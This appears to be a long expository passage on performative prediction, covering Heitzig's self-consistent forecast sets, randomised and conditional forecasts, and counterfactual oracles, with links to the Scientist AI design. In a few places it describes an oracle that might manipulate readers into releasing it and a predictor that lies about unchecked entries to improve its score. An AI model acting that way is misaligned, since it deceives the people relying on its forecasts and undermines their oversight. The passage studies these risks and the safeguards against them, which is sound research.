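In Heitzig's construction, f(C) is the probability of the event once the forecaster has published the set C. Publishing a set with one member has the same effect as publishing that number, so f({p}) = g(p). The empty set ∅ represents silence, so f(∅) = s. A set C is weakly self-consistent if it contains f(C). The full range is therefore always weakly self-consistent, because it contains every probability, while silence never is, because the empty set has no members.

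The cautious authority locks down if the highest value in the set is 0.5 or more. If no value reaches 0.5, the outbreak has probability 0.8, which is not in the set. Otherwise it has probability 0.2. The sets that pass are therefore those that contain 0.2 and at least one value of 0.5 or more, such as {0.2, 0.5}, {0.2, 0.8} and {0.2, 0.93}. These sets share only 0.2, and {0.2} alone fails, so no passing set is contained in all the others. The narrowest range that passes is 0.2 to 0.5, but its upper end is there only to trigger the lockdown, since no report would make the probability of an outbreak 0.5.

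This leaves the forecaster a good deal of freedom. If the authority acted on the midpoint of her range, she could use that freedom to decide whether there is a lockdown. If she publishes 0.2 to 0.8, the midpoint is 0.5, the authority locks down, and the probability is 0.2. If she publishes 0.1 to 0.8, the midpoint is 0.45, the authority does nothing, and the probability is 0.8. Both ranges contain the resulting probability, so she passes the test either way.

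Heitzig wants to take choices like this away from automated forecasters. He starts from forecasts with several self-consistent values, as in the bank run, where a system has to pick one and could learn to influence events through how it picks. A rule that singles out one set in advance would remove that choice. Weak self-consistency can't supply the rule, because there is no smallest weakly self-consistent set.

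### A stricter test that some set always passes

The stricter test looks at every part of the set as well as the whole. Let F(C) be the collection of probabilities that follow when the forecaster publishes the various subsets of C, with silence counted as one of them:

F(C) = { f(C′) : C′ is a subset of C }

C is strongly self-consistent if F(C) = C. This means that the resulting probability is in the set whichever part of the set people hear, and that every member of the set results from publishing some part of it. A newspaper that quoted only the upper figure could not move the probability outside the set. With the cautious authority, the range from 0.2 to 0.5 fails both conditions. Publishing only its lower end leads to 0.8, which is outside the range, and publishing any part of it never leads to 0.5. The full range fails the second condition, since the authority's reactions produce only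 0.2 and 0.8.

Some set always passes this test, and the proof works because F is monotone. If one set contains another, it has all the subsets of the smaller set and some more, so F of the larger set contains F of the smaller. This holds however f behaves. In the outbreak example a higher published number makes an outbreak less likely, so Tarski's theorem did not apply to numbers, but F grows with its input all the same. The theorem Heitzig uses, usually called the Knaster–Tarski theorem, covers any monotone map on a complete lattice, which is an ordered collection where every family of members has a greatest lower bound and a least upper bound. Sets of probabilities ordered by inclusion form such a lattice. The lower bound of a family is the part its members have in common, and the upper bound is their union. For sets, the argument goes as follows:

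1. Call a set C sealed if F(C) lies inside C. The full range is sealed, because every reaction is a number from 0 to 1.
2. Let L be the part that all sealed sets have in common. L lies inside each sealed set C, so F(L) lies inside F(C), which lies inside C. Since this is true of every sealed set, F(L) lies inside L, and L is sealed too.
3. Because F(L) lies inside L, F(F(L)) lies inside F(L), so F(L) is also sealed. L lies inside every sealed set, so it lies inside F(L).
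4. Therefore F(L) = L. Any other set with F(C) = C is sealed and contains L, so L is the smallest.

The proof does not depend on continuity or on how far apart two probabilities are, so it holds despite the outbreak's jump at 0.5. This helps a forecaster who has no number to publish.

Silence is never strongly self-consistent. The empty set is a subset of every set, so F(C) always contains s, the probability after silence. F(∅) is therefore {s}, not ∅, and every strongly self-consistent set contains s. Kripke's smallest fixed point can leave a sentence without a truth value, but Heitzig's always contains at least one probability, because the outcome still has a probability when the forecaster says nothing. In the outbreak example, under the law that requires a published number, s is the 0.8 that the forecaster knew and could not announce by itself, and every set she can now publish includes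 it.

When people's reactions don't affect the outcome, the rule gives the ordinary forecast. If the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.3 whatever she publishes, then F(C) is {0.3} for every C, and {0.3} is the only set that passes.

### The outbreak, starting from silence

To find the smallest set, Heitzig starts with the empty set and applies F repeatedly. Suppose again that the authority is cautious and does nothing after a blank. Silence leads to 0.8, so the first step gives {0.8}. The subsets of {0.8} are silence, which leads to 0.8, and {0.8} itself, which leads to a lockdown and 0.2. The second step therefore gives {0.2, 0.8}. This set has four subsets:

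| What the forecaster publishes | Highest value | What the authority does | Probability of an outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | none | no lockdown | 0.8 |
| {0.2} | 0.2 | no lockdown | 0.8 |
| {0.8} | 0.8 | lockdown | 0.2 |
| {0.2, 0.8} | 0.8 | lockdown | 0.2 |

The reactions are 0.2 and 0.8, so F returns the same set, which makes {0.2, 0.8} strongly self-consistent. If the authority had locked down after a blank, the first step would have given {0.2} and the second {0.2, 0.8} again.

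No other set passes, even if the authority isn't cautious. It is enough that the authority reacts to single numbers as before and that every report leads to either 0.2 or 0.8. A set that passes can then contain only those two values. It must contain s, which is one of them, and it must also contain the other, because publishing s by itself leads to that value. If the authority took partial measures after a blank, so that s was 0.5, the smallest set that passes for the cautious authority would be {0.2, 0.5, 0.8}.

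With the cautious authority, publishing the set {0.2, 0.8} works better than publishing nothing or a single number. The authority locks down, and the outbreak has probability 0.2, which is in the set. Under the law that requires a published forecast, publishing nothing would have left the risk at 0.8. Publishing 0.5 would also have led to a lockdown, but the forecast would have been 0.3 too high.

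The benefit comes from the authority's caution, though, not from the set. An authority that looked at the lowest value, 0.2, would do nothing, and the outbreak would have probability 0.8, four times as high as with the cautious authority. The forecaster would have published the same set, and it would have passed the same test.

### How the reaction to silence picks the equilibrium

In the bank example, 0.2 and 0.8 are both self-consistent, and under Heitzig's rule the forecaster publishes one of them, depending on how depositors would react to no forecast. If they would stay calm, s is 0.2. Publishing 0.2 also leads to 0.2, so the smallest set is {0.2}. If they would take a missing forecast as bad news, s is 0.8 and the smallest set is {0.8}. A rumour that a missing forecast means trouble would therefore oblige her to publish 0.8 and cause the run, although 0.2 would have been just as accurate.

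Heitzig's own example is a startup whose prospects depend on the forecast its founder hears. If the founder hears a single number p, the startup's probability of success is

g(p) = p − (25/36)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)(3p + 1)

The product is zero at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, so these are the self-consistent numbers. A forecaster who starts a little below 0.8 and keeps announcing the last result drifts down to 0.1, and one who starts a little above it climbs to 0.9.

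Ambiguity unsettles the founder. If a set has midpoint m and its highest and lowest values are w apart, the probability of success is

f(C) = (1 − 0.6w) × g(m) + 0.6w × 0.4

so a wider set pulls the outcome towards 0.4, which is also the probability after silence. When Heitzig iterates from silence, he gets a solid stretch from 0.10 to about 0.26 plus scattered single values up to 0.40. The set contains 0.1 but neither 0.8 nor 0.9. Silence leads to 0.4, which is below 0.8, so the process slides into the pessimistic equilibrium and never finds the optimistic ones. Heitzig calls the result both good and awkward, since the set is as small as possible but comes out in fragments.

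He avoids the fragments by allowing only ranges. The test then asks for a range that exactly spans the reactions to its sub-ranges and to silence. Suppose g is continuous, a higher number never lowers the probability, and a range never provokes a reaction outside the reactions to the individual values in it. Heitzig proves that the smallest such range then runs from s to the equilibrium that trial and error reaches from s. The founder who dislikes ambiguity breaks the last condition, but a founder who reacts only to the midpoint of a range meets all three. For this simpler founder, three different reactions to silence give:

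| Probability of success after silence | Smallest self-consistent range | Midpoint | Probability of success once the range is published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.10 to 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 0.79 | 0.10 to 0.79 | 0.445 | 0.35 |
| 0.81 | 0.81 to 0.90 | 0.855 | 0.86 |

A difference of 0.02 in the effect of abstaining changes the startup's chances from about one in three to more than four in five. In the first two rows, the founder would have done better with no forecast.

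0.79 leads down to 0.1, even though 0.9 is much closer. Heitzig considers running the range to the nearest stable equilibrium instead and rejects the idea, partly because the result may not be self-consistent. For example, the range from 0.79 to 0.90 is not self-consistent, because publishing 0.79 leads to about 0.788, which is outside the range. He also defends leaving out the equilibria on the other side of 0.8, because somebody who starts from the no-information baseline would never reach them.

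He also describes an even-handed variant, the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains s and every self-consistent number. For the startup this is the whole range from 0.1 to 0.9, and the ambiguity-averse founder who hears it ends up with a probability of about 0.41. For the bank it is {0.2, 0.8}. Treating the equilibria alike doesn't make the report's effects neutral, because depositors who look at the highest value would run and those who look at the lowest would stay calm. Heitzig leaves open which variant is better.

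The smallest set can also be vaguer than it needs to be. Consider regional authorities whose thresholds run from 0.3 to 0.7, where the only number that comes true if published is 0.5. Suppose they all act on the highest value in a set and do nothing after a blank. Silence then leads to a probability of 0.8, publishing 0.8 leads to 0.2, and publishing 0.2 leads back to 0.8, so the rule returns {0.2, 0.8} and omits 0.5. These are the values a forecaster would alternate between if she began with silence and kept correcting herself. The even-handed variant, {0.2, 0.5, 0.8}, includes 0.5, but its highest value makes every region lock down, and the probability is again 0.2. A forecaster who knows g would do better here to ignore the rule and publish 0.5.

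### What the forecaster has to know

The strict test depends on the reaction to every subset, so the forecaster has to know f even for reports she will never make. A set of two values has four subsets, and a set of ten has 1,024. Restricting her to ranges with endpoints in whole percentages leaves 5,151 ranges plus silence. Under the conditions of Heitzig's theorem on ranges, she needs to know only g and s. But one of those conditions is that a higher number never lowers the probability, so the theorem doesn't cover the outbreak.

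The existence proof didn't require f to be continuous, but continuity matters when the forecaster has to compute the set. In the outbreak example, the iteration ended after two steps because there were only two outcomes. In general, it can go on adding values forever. If the forecaster uses only closed sets, which include their own edges, and f is continuous, the growing sets converge on the smallest self-consistent one. If f jumps, they may converge on a set that isn't self-consistent.

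Heitzig also gives a version that always stops, which rounds outwards at every step, for example to whole percentages. The final range still contains the probability that follows its publication. With rounding to whole percentages, the range is at most one percentage point too wide at each end to pass the strict test exactly.

Learning the reactions to each possible report is harder than computing with them, because the forecaster sees only the outcome that follows the report she makes. Suppose she publishes {0.2, 0.8} every time the outbreak example recurs, and the cautious authority always locks down, so outbreaks follow about one report in five. If she had wrongly thought that a blank bulletin leads to an outbreak probability of 0.5, she would have published {0.2, 0.5, 0.8}, and outbreaks would still have followed about one report in five. She could not discover the mistake from her records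 unless she tried leaving the bulletin blank, which might lead to an outbreak.

Heitzig lists how to estimate f for reports nobody has made as an open question. He partly answers a related question, how to score a forecaster who reports sets. She can privately predict a single probability for the set she publishes, here 0.2, and an ordinary scoring rule can grade that prediction against what happens. This does not test her estimates for the other subsets, even though her choice of set depends on them.

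### What the audience has to do with a set

For {0.2, 0.8} to bring on a lockdown, the authority has to respond to the set itself. If it instead turns the set into a single probability q and acts on q, it is in the same position as after a blank forecast, because the outbreak has probability g(q), which never equals q. Suppose it takes the average, 0.5. It then locks down, which makes the probability of an outbreak 0.2, so its belief is 0.3 too high. The set still passes the strict test because g(q) is always 0.2 or 0.8. The strong self-consistency of the published set therefore doesn't make anybody's belief accurate.

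The cautious authority avoids this by not acting on its best estimate. It can work out that an outbreak has probability 0.2 once it has locked down, but it must keep the lockdown in place because the published list still contains 0.8. Its reaction is therefore publication-triggered. If it noticed over the years that outbreaks follow only one in five such reports, and began to read {0.2, 0.8} as 0.2, it would stop locking down and the probability would rise to 0.8.

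The forecaster could not be blamed for that outbreak, because her set covers both probabilities that the authority's decision can produce and so is true whatever the authority does. The set is less trivial than the full range, because it rules out 0.5 and everything else between the two values. But the authority can't tell from the set which probability goes with which decision, and that is what it would most like to know when deciding on a lockdown.

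### The link to Scientist AI

Heitzig wrote the paper with Scientist AI in mind, a design from the research organisation LawZero for a system that predicts events without having goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposed the design, already acknowledged that the system's answers would affect the world through the people who act on them, and it named performative prediction as one of the subtler concerns this raises.

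Bengio and colleagues divide such a system into two parts. The Predictor estimates probabilities and learns from a fixed body of data, and its training must not reward it for the effects of its answers. The code around it, which they call the Scaffold, decides what to release. The Predictor needs no fixed point, because it answers questions of the form "how likely is this event if the system releases q?", and each q has one answer. In the outbreak example, those answers make up the reaction function g. The fixed-point problem arises only when the Scaffold has to choose a q.

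When several numbers are self-consistent, Bengio and colleagues require the Scaffold to choose among them by explicit, auditable criteria, such as preferring the number with the lower predicted probability of harm. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, an overview of the same design, suggest a choice that ignores consequences, such as the prediction that "commits the least about the future". They also say that getting accurate answers to questions about hypothetical outputs remains an open problem. Heitzig's proposal leaves the same problem unsolved.

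Heitzig offers his smallest set as a criterion for the Scaffold's choice. The set follows from a rule fixed in advance, it treats high and low probabilities alike, and an auditor can recompute it. He admits that it doesn't fit the current design, because the Scaffold releases one output and his rule produces a set.

The two criteria can select different forecasts for the bank. A Scaffold that chooses the less harmful forecast releases 0.2, and depositors stay calm. Heitzig's rule releases {0.8} if silence would have started a run, and that forecast causes one. The advantage of his rule is that the system never weighs outcomes when it decides what to publish, and Scientist AI's designers are trying to keep such weighing out of the Predictor. But the harm criterion is not hidden agency either, since people choose it in advance and can inspect it, and in this case it gives an equally truthful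 answer with a quarter of the risk of a run. Someone who prefers Heitzig's rule has to think that an automated forecaster's estimates of harm are too unreliable, or too easy to manipulate, to determine which forecast is published.

Heitzig also sees a use for sets in the part of the system that blocks dangerous outputs. Instead of comparing one estimate of harm with a threshold, it could use the highest of a set of estimates to choose between releasing the output, abstaining, and deferring the decision. Bengio and colleagues measure harm against what would happen if the system abstained, and Heitzig's iteration also starts from that outcome, so both depend on what people do when the system gives no answer. Suppose a legislature changed the default after a blank bulletin from no lockdown to lockdown. Any outbreak forecast below 0.5 would then prevent a lockdown, so Bengio and colleagues' measure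 would attribute harm to it, whereas before the change the measure attributed harm to no forecast. Heitzig's set would still be {0.2, 0.8}. In the bank example, a change in what depositors do after a blank would alter both the harm measure and the set.

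## Randomised, conditional and counterfactual forecasts compared with silence

Heitzig's set always contains s, so a forecaster who reports the set has to know what the authority would do after a blank bulletin. If she publishes a number every week, she does not need to know this. In the outbreak example every number will be wrong, but if she draws it at random she can make her errors cancel out.

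### Errors that cancel on average

Suppose she tosses a fair coin each week to choose between 0.49 and 0.51.

| Published number | Share of weeks | What the authority does | Probability of an outbreak | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | half | no lockdown | 0.8 | 0.31 too low |
| 0.51 | half | lockdown | 0.2 | 0.31 too high |
| Average: 0.50 | | | 0.5 | 0 |

Over many weeks her forecasts average 0.5 and outbreaks follow half of them, so her record shows no bias. If she stayed silent, there would be no forecasts to compare with the outcomes. Her record is unbiased only if the coin is fair. If she published 0.49 six times in ten, her forecasts would average 0.498 and outbreaks would follow 56% of them.

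Anyone who sees this week's number and knows the authority's rule can still predict an error of 0.31, slightly more than the 0.3 the forecaster would get by always publishing 0.5. When the authority tossed a coin at its threshold, a forecast of 0.5 was right until the toss. Here the forecaster tosses her coin before publishing, so her number is wrong as soon as the authority reads it.

Perdomo judges forecasts by a list of tests. Each test gives a weight c(p) to every number p the forecaster might publish, and she passes if her errors, multiplied by these weights, average out to roughly zero. If the only weight is 1 for every number, she passes whenever forecasts and outcomes have the same average. For other weights, the coin forecaster's average is

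½ × 0.31 × c(0.49) − ½ × 0.31 × c(0.51)

With the weight c(p) = p, the average is about 0.003, which few records would reveal. With a weight of 1 below 0.5 and −1 from 0.5 upwards, it is 0.31. As the forecaster moves her two numbers closer to 0.5, the average shrinks to zero for every continuous weight but stays near 0.3 for the weight that jumps at 0.5. The authority looks only at which side of 0.5 the number falls on, and her forecasts mislead it about that every time.

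Perdomo proves that a forecaster can achieve this balance for any reaction, however abruptly it jumps, without knowing the reaction beforehand. Statisticians already had algorithms that keep errors balanced against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. An audience that reacts to forecasts is a milder version of that opponent, so the same algorithms work. For each number the forecaster might publish, one of these algorithms, K29, adds up her past errors (outcome minus forecast), giving more weight to errors from forecasts near that number. A positive sum means that forecasts near that number have been too low. She publishes a number at which the sum is zero. In the outbreak example, forecasts below 0.5 turn out too low and forecasts above it too high, so she ends up publishing numbers close to 0.5. After n weeks, she can pick at random one of the forecasting rules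 she has used so far, and the remaining imbalance shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

Randomising has the advantage that the forecaster needs only her own records, whereas a forecaster who declares that a blank means "any number I published would be wrong" has to know g to say so truthfully.

But balanced forecasts can be useless, as Perdomo shows with an example in which the event's probability always ends up 0.01 away from the forecast. If the forecaster announces p, the event has probability p + 0.01 when p is 0.5 or less, and p − 0.01 when it is more, so no single forecast matches the probability it produces. A forecaster who mixes equally between 0.5 and a number just above it passes every continuous test, yet her expected squared error is about 0.25, almost the largest possible in this example. If she announced 0, the event's probability and her expected squared error would both be 0.01.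 Perdomo concludes that a good forecaster should also use her influence to steer events. That is a lot to ask of a forecaster, because announcing 1 would give her the same expected error as announcing 0 but make the event almost certain instead of very unlikely.

The coin forecaster also affects how many outbreaks occur. If the outbreak example recurred for 100 weeks, her coin tosses would lead to about 50 outbreaks. A false forecast of 0.5 every week would lead to 20, and silence under the law that requires a published number would lead to 80.

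Her method also works only if the authority takes her numbers at face value. An authority that knows how she chooses them and acts on its own belief will infer from 0.49 that an outbreak has probability 0.8. It then locks down, which lowers the probability to 0.2. Each of her two numbers then has the same problem as a blank, because no belief the authority forms after seeing it is accurate.

### Stable mixtures of models

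In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo extend randomisation to whole prediction models. They call a mixture of models stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produced. The coin forecaster comes close to stability. Outbreaks follow half of her forecasts, so the best single number for her data is 0.5, with an expected squared error of 0.25. Her own expected squared error is 0.16 + 0.31² = 0.2561, and the difference shrinks to zero as her two numbers approach 0.5.

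Their main theorem covers every "no-regret" learning method, meaning one whose average loss ends up nearly as low as that of the best fixed model in hindsight. If the forecaster runs such a method and then draws at random from the models it produced, the mixture is approximately stable however outcomes react to the forecasts. They illustrate this with the example in which a forecast of 1/2 or more makes the outcome 0 and a lower forecast makes it 1. A forecaster who starts at 1 and then announces the average of all past outcomes gives forecasts of 1, 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2 and 3/7, which settle at 1/2. The outcomes still alternate between 0 and 1, and anyone who knows the rule can predict each one.

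This kind of stability compares her only with rivals who use the same model throughout. Treutlein and Hudson's *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* measures regret against a rival who knows each published prediction and the probability it leads to. It proves that, if the reaction is continuous, a forecaster's average regret against this rival goes to zero if and only if her average prediction error does. The coin forecaster falls behind such a rival by 0.31², or about 0.1, every week.

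Finding a stable mixture takes time, because the forecaster has to publish from many models and see how people respond. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo cut the number of models to roughly d × log(1/ε), where d is the number of parameters and ε the remaining instability. This helps an organisation that can release only a few dozen models a year. They also show that if the reaction is weak and smooth enough, the average of the mixture is also a stable model. For a single probability scored by squared error, the slope of the reaction must be at most 1. The outbreak example fails this condition because its reaction jumps. Averaging the coin forecaster's two numbers gives 0.5, and publishing 0.5 leads to a probability of 0.2.

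For the Wisconsin dropout scores, Farina and Perdomo point out that a student responds to the particular prediction made about them, whatever mixture it came from. The department might have no reason to replace a stable mixture, because no other model would have done better across all students. But students near the cut-off could still get scores that were predictably too high or too low.

### Randomising between silence and a number

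Suppose the forecaster leaves the bulletin blank nine weeks in ten and publishes 0.5 in the tenth. That week the authority sees 0.5 and locks down, and the forecast is 0.3 too high. The blanks make her errors less frequent but no smaller, because the authority reacts to the current bulletin. They could change the accuracy of the forecasts she publishes only if people reacted differently to a number because it was rare. That would give a new reaction function, which might or might not have a self-consistent forecast.

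The coin forecaster can replace one of its numbers with a blank. If the authority acts on its belief, and believes 0.49 after a blank, then choosing at random between a blank and 0.51 produces the same balanced average, with the same error of 0.31 each week. If the law forbids a lockdown without a published number, the authority can correctly believe 0.8 after a blank, so there is no error to correct. Publishing 0.5 in some weeks would then add false forecasts, although it would also lead to lockdowns that prevent outbreaks.

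### Conditional forecasts

The forecaster can also publish "0.2 with a lockdown, 0.8 without". These are the two numbers in Heitzig's set, but now the authority can see which decision leads to which. The statement is true whether or not the authority locks down, and unlike a blank bulletin, it conveys what the forecaster knows.

Boeken and colleagues solve their Covid-19 example by giving policy makers a forecast for each policy instead of a single number. If policy makers choose the policy with the lower probability of many infections, the correct forecast of that probability is 1 without distancing and 0 with it. Climate scientists do something similar when they project global temperatures under several air pollution scenarios.

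The authority also has to change its rule, because it can't apply "lock down if the probability of an outbreak is 0.5 or more" to two probabilities. It has to base its decision on the risk without a lockdown, or compare the risks with and without one.

Conditioning does not always remove the forecast's influence. Boeken and colleagues prove that every causal model with a given structure has a correct conditional forecast if and only if the conditioning variable separates the forecast from the outcome in that structure. Roughly, this means that the forecast can affect the outcome only through that variable, and no hidden factor can affect both the variable and the outcome.

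Households that read the bulletin can break this condition. Suppose they stay at home if the forecast for "no lockdown" is 0.5 or more, and their caution lowers that risk from 0.8 to 0.4. If the forecaster publishes 0.8 for that case, the risk without a lockdown is 0.4, and if she publishes 0.4, it is 0.8. She can repair the forecast by conditioning on households too:

| | Households stay at home | Households go out |
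|---|---|---|
| Lockdown | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| No lockdown | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Each additional group that reads the bulletin and can react in two ways doubles the table, so ten such groups require 1,024 entries. The forecaster has to know the effect of every combination of reactions, but needs none of this knowledge to leave the bulletin blank.

A forecaster who gives a separate risk for each action may publish a wrong number without being found out. Suppose the authority locks down whenever the forecast risk without a lockdown is 0.5 or more. The forecast "0.2 with a lockdown, 0.8 without" then leads to a lockdown, so only the 0.2 can be checked. Suppose also that the 0.2 is right, but that cautious households would have kept the risk at 0.4 without a lockdown, so the 0.8 is wrong. Boeken and colleagues call a forecast observationally correct if it is right for every action that can still follow it,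 and counterfactually correct if it is right for the others. This forecast is observationally correct but not counterfactually correct.

A forecaster who cares about her score can mislead through entries that nobody can check. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No single prediction is self-consistent, and the one with the best expected score is exactly 70%, so these patients get no extra care. If the unit asks for both risks, a predictor trained for accuracy does best to report 90% without extra care and an even higher risk with it. The unit then withholds the care, and only the accurate 90% is scored. The lie improves the expected score because an outcome with probability 0.9 is easier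 to predict than one with probability 0.2, with expected squared errors of 0.09 and 0.16 respectively.

The outbreak forecaster has no such motive, since outbreak risks of 0.2 and 0.8 give the same expected squared error. But if a lockdown reduced the risk only to 0.3, her expected squared error would be 0.21 with a lockdown and 0.16 without one. She could then improve her score by falsely claiming that a lockdown makes an outbreak almost certain.

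Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot prevent this in general, even when the forecast affects the outcome only through the action. Earlier researchers suggested that the decision-maker choose at random among all the actions, so that every entry is sometimes tested. Hudson objects that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random.

Hudson proposes using several predictors and rewarding each one with its own score minus the average score of the others. If a predictor steers the unit towards an easier case, the others score better too, so the gain cancels. The decision-maker also follows the most favourable prediction for each action. If the predictors understate the value of the best action, any one of them can report it honestly, which leads the decision-maker to choose that action, and earn a higher reward by being more accurate than the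 rest. Hudson's proof assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities, and the experiments supporting it use a toy environment. A human forecaster whose pay doesn't depend on her score would not need such a scheme.

### Counterfactual forecasts

A forecaster who doesn't know which reactions to list can condition her forecast on her own silence. Under the law that requires a published number, she would write, "If I had published nothing, the probability would have been 0.8." She can make such a statement for any reaction function, because silence always leads to some probability s, and publishing the statement does not change what would have happened without it.

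Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, built a training method on this idea. An oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions, and they worried that a capable one might use its answers to manipulate its readers into releasing it. Their "counterfactual oracle" works as follows:

1. The oracle gives its answer.
2. With a small probability, an "erasure" happens. Nobody reads the answer, and an automated system later compares it with what happened and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
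3. Otherwise the operators shut the oracle down with no reward, and only then read the answer.

The oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by influencing readers. Its best answer is the expected outcome given that nobody reads it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. The network's error fell to zero for unread predictions but not for those that people read. For example, a company that would have made 6 without a forecast makes 7.8 if people read a forecast of 6. A self-consistent forecast for this company would be 10.5, since 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle does not give this forecast because it is trained to predict the profit the company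 would make if nobody read the forecast.

The outbreak forecaster could learn s in the same way, by destroying one bulletin in twenty before the authority sees it. She would get only two or three training examples a year. If the authority did nothing in those weeks, each would carry an outbreak risk of 0.8, whereas publishing a forecast of 0.8 would have reduced the risk to 0.2. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model the system uses to choose its answer, so no real bulletins need to be destroyed. The quality of the answer then depends on the accuracy of that model.

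The forecast depends on what people do in the weeks when it is erased. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that the operators must not put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first would then predict a world in which people had read the second one's answer. The same problem arises if the law requires a lockdown after a blank bulletin, because the forecast then no longer gives the risk without a lockdown. The forecaster correctly reports 0.2 for a week without a forecast, and if the authority takes this as reassurance and doesn't lock down, the risk returns to 0.8.

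According to Heitzig, a 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues and the later overview by Fornasiere and colleagues suggest asking a Scientist AI only counterfactual questions. Heitzig objects that the asker always expected to read the answer. This matters when the outcome depends on what the reader comes to believe, because the answer then describes a world other than the actual one.

One reply is that the counterfactual forecast is still true of the world it describes. How much that helps depends on what the reader wants. The authority wants to know whether to lock down, and if blanks lead to no lockdown, 0.8 is the figure it needs. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* similarly says that people who ask about future risks want the answer to be a self-negating prophecy. The founder in Heitzig's startup example wants to know how her company will do. Without a forecast, it succeeds with probability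 0.4. If she hears 0.4 and takes it at face value, the probability falls to about 0.31, although a forecast of 0.9 would have been accurate. Here Heitzig's objection is right, and the counterfactual forecast has the same fault as any other number that becomes wrong once she hears it.

The other reply is that a system trained only on unread answers has no incentive to steer its readers, even if those answers would be wrong as ordinary forecasts. Treutlein and Hudson also describe removing the incentive by training on historical data that the system cannot influence. Such a system may still look for self-consistent answers once people act on its predictions, and they warn that some of those answers could have bad consequences.

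They conclude that the safest oracles would predict only what they cannot influence. Armstrong and O'Rourke likewise recommend questions whose best answer is the same whether the oracle answers or leaves a blank. In the outbreak example, "Will there be an outbreak?" fails this test. The better answer is "yes" after a blank, but "no" once the authority has read "yes" and locked down. Some Covid-19 forecasters avoided the problem by predicting only a short time ahead, before any new restrictions could have much effect. Such a forecast can be correct, but the authority learns little from it about what a lockdown would achieve.
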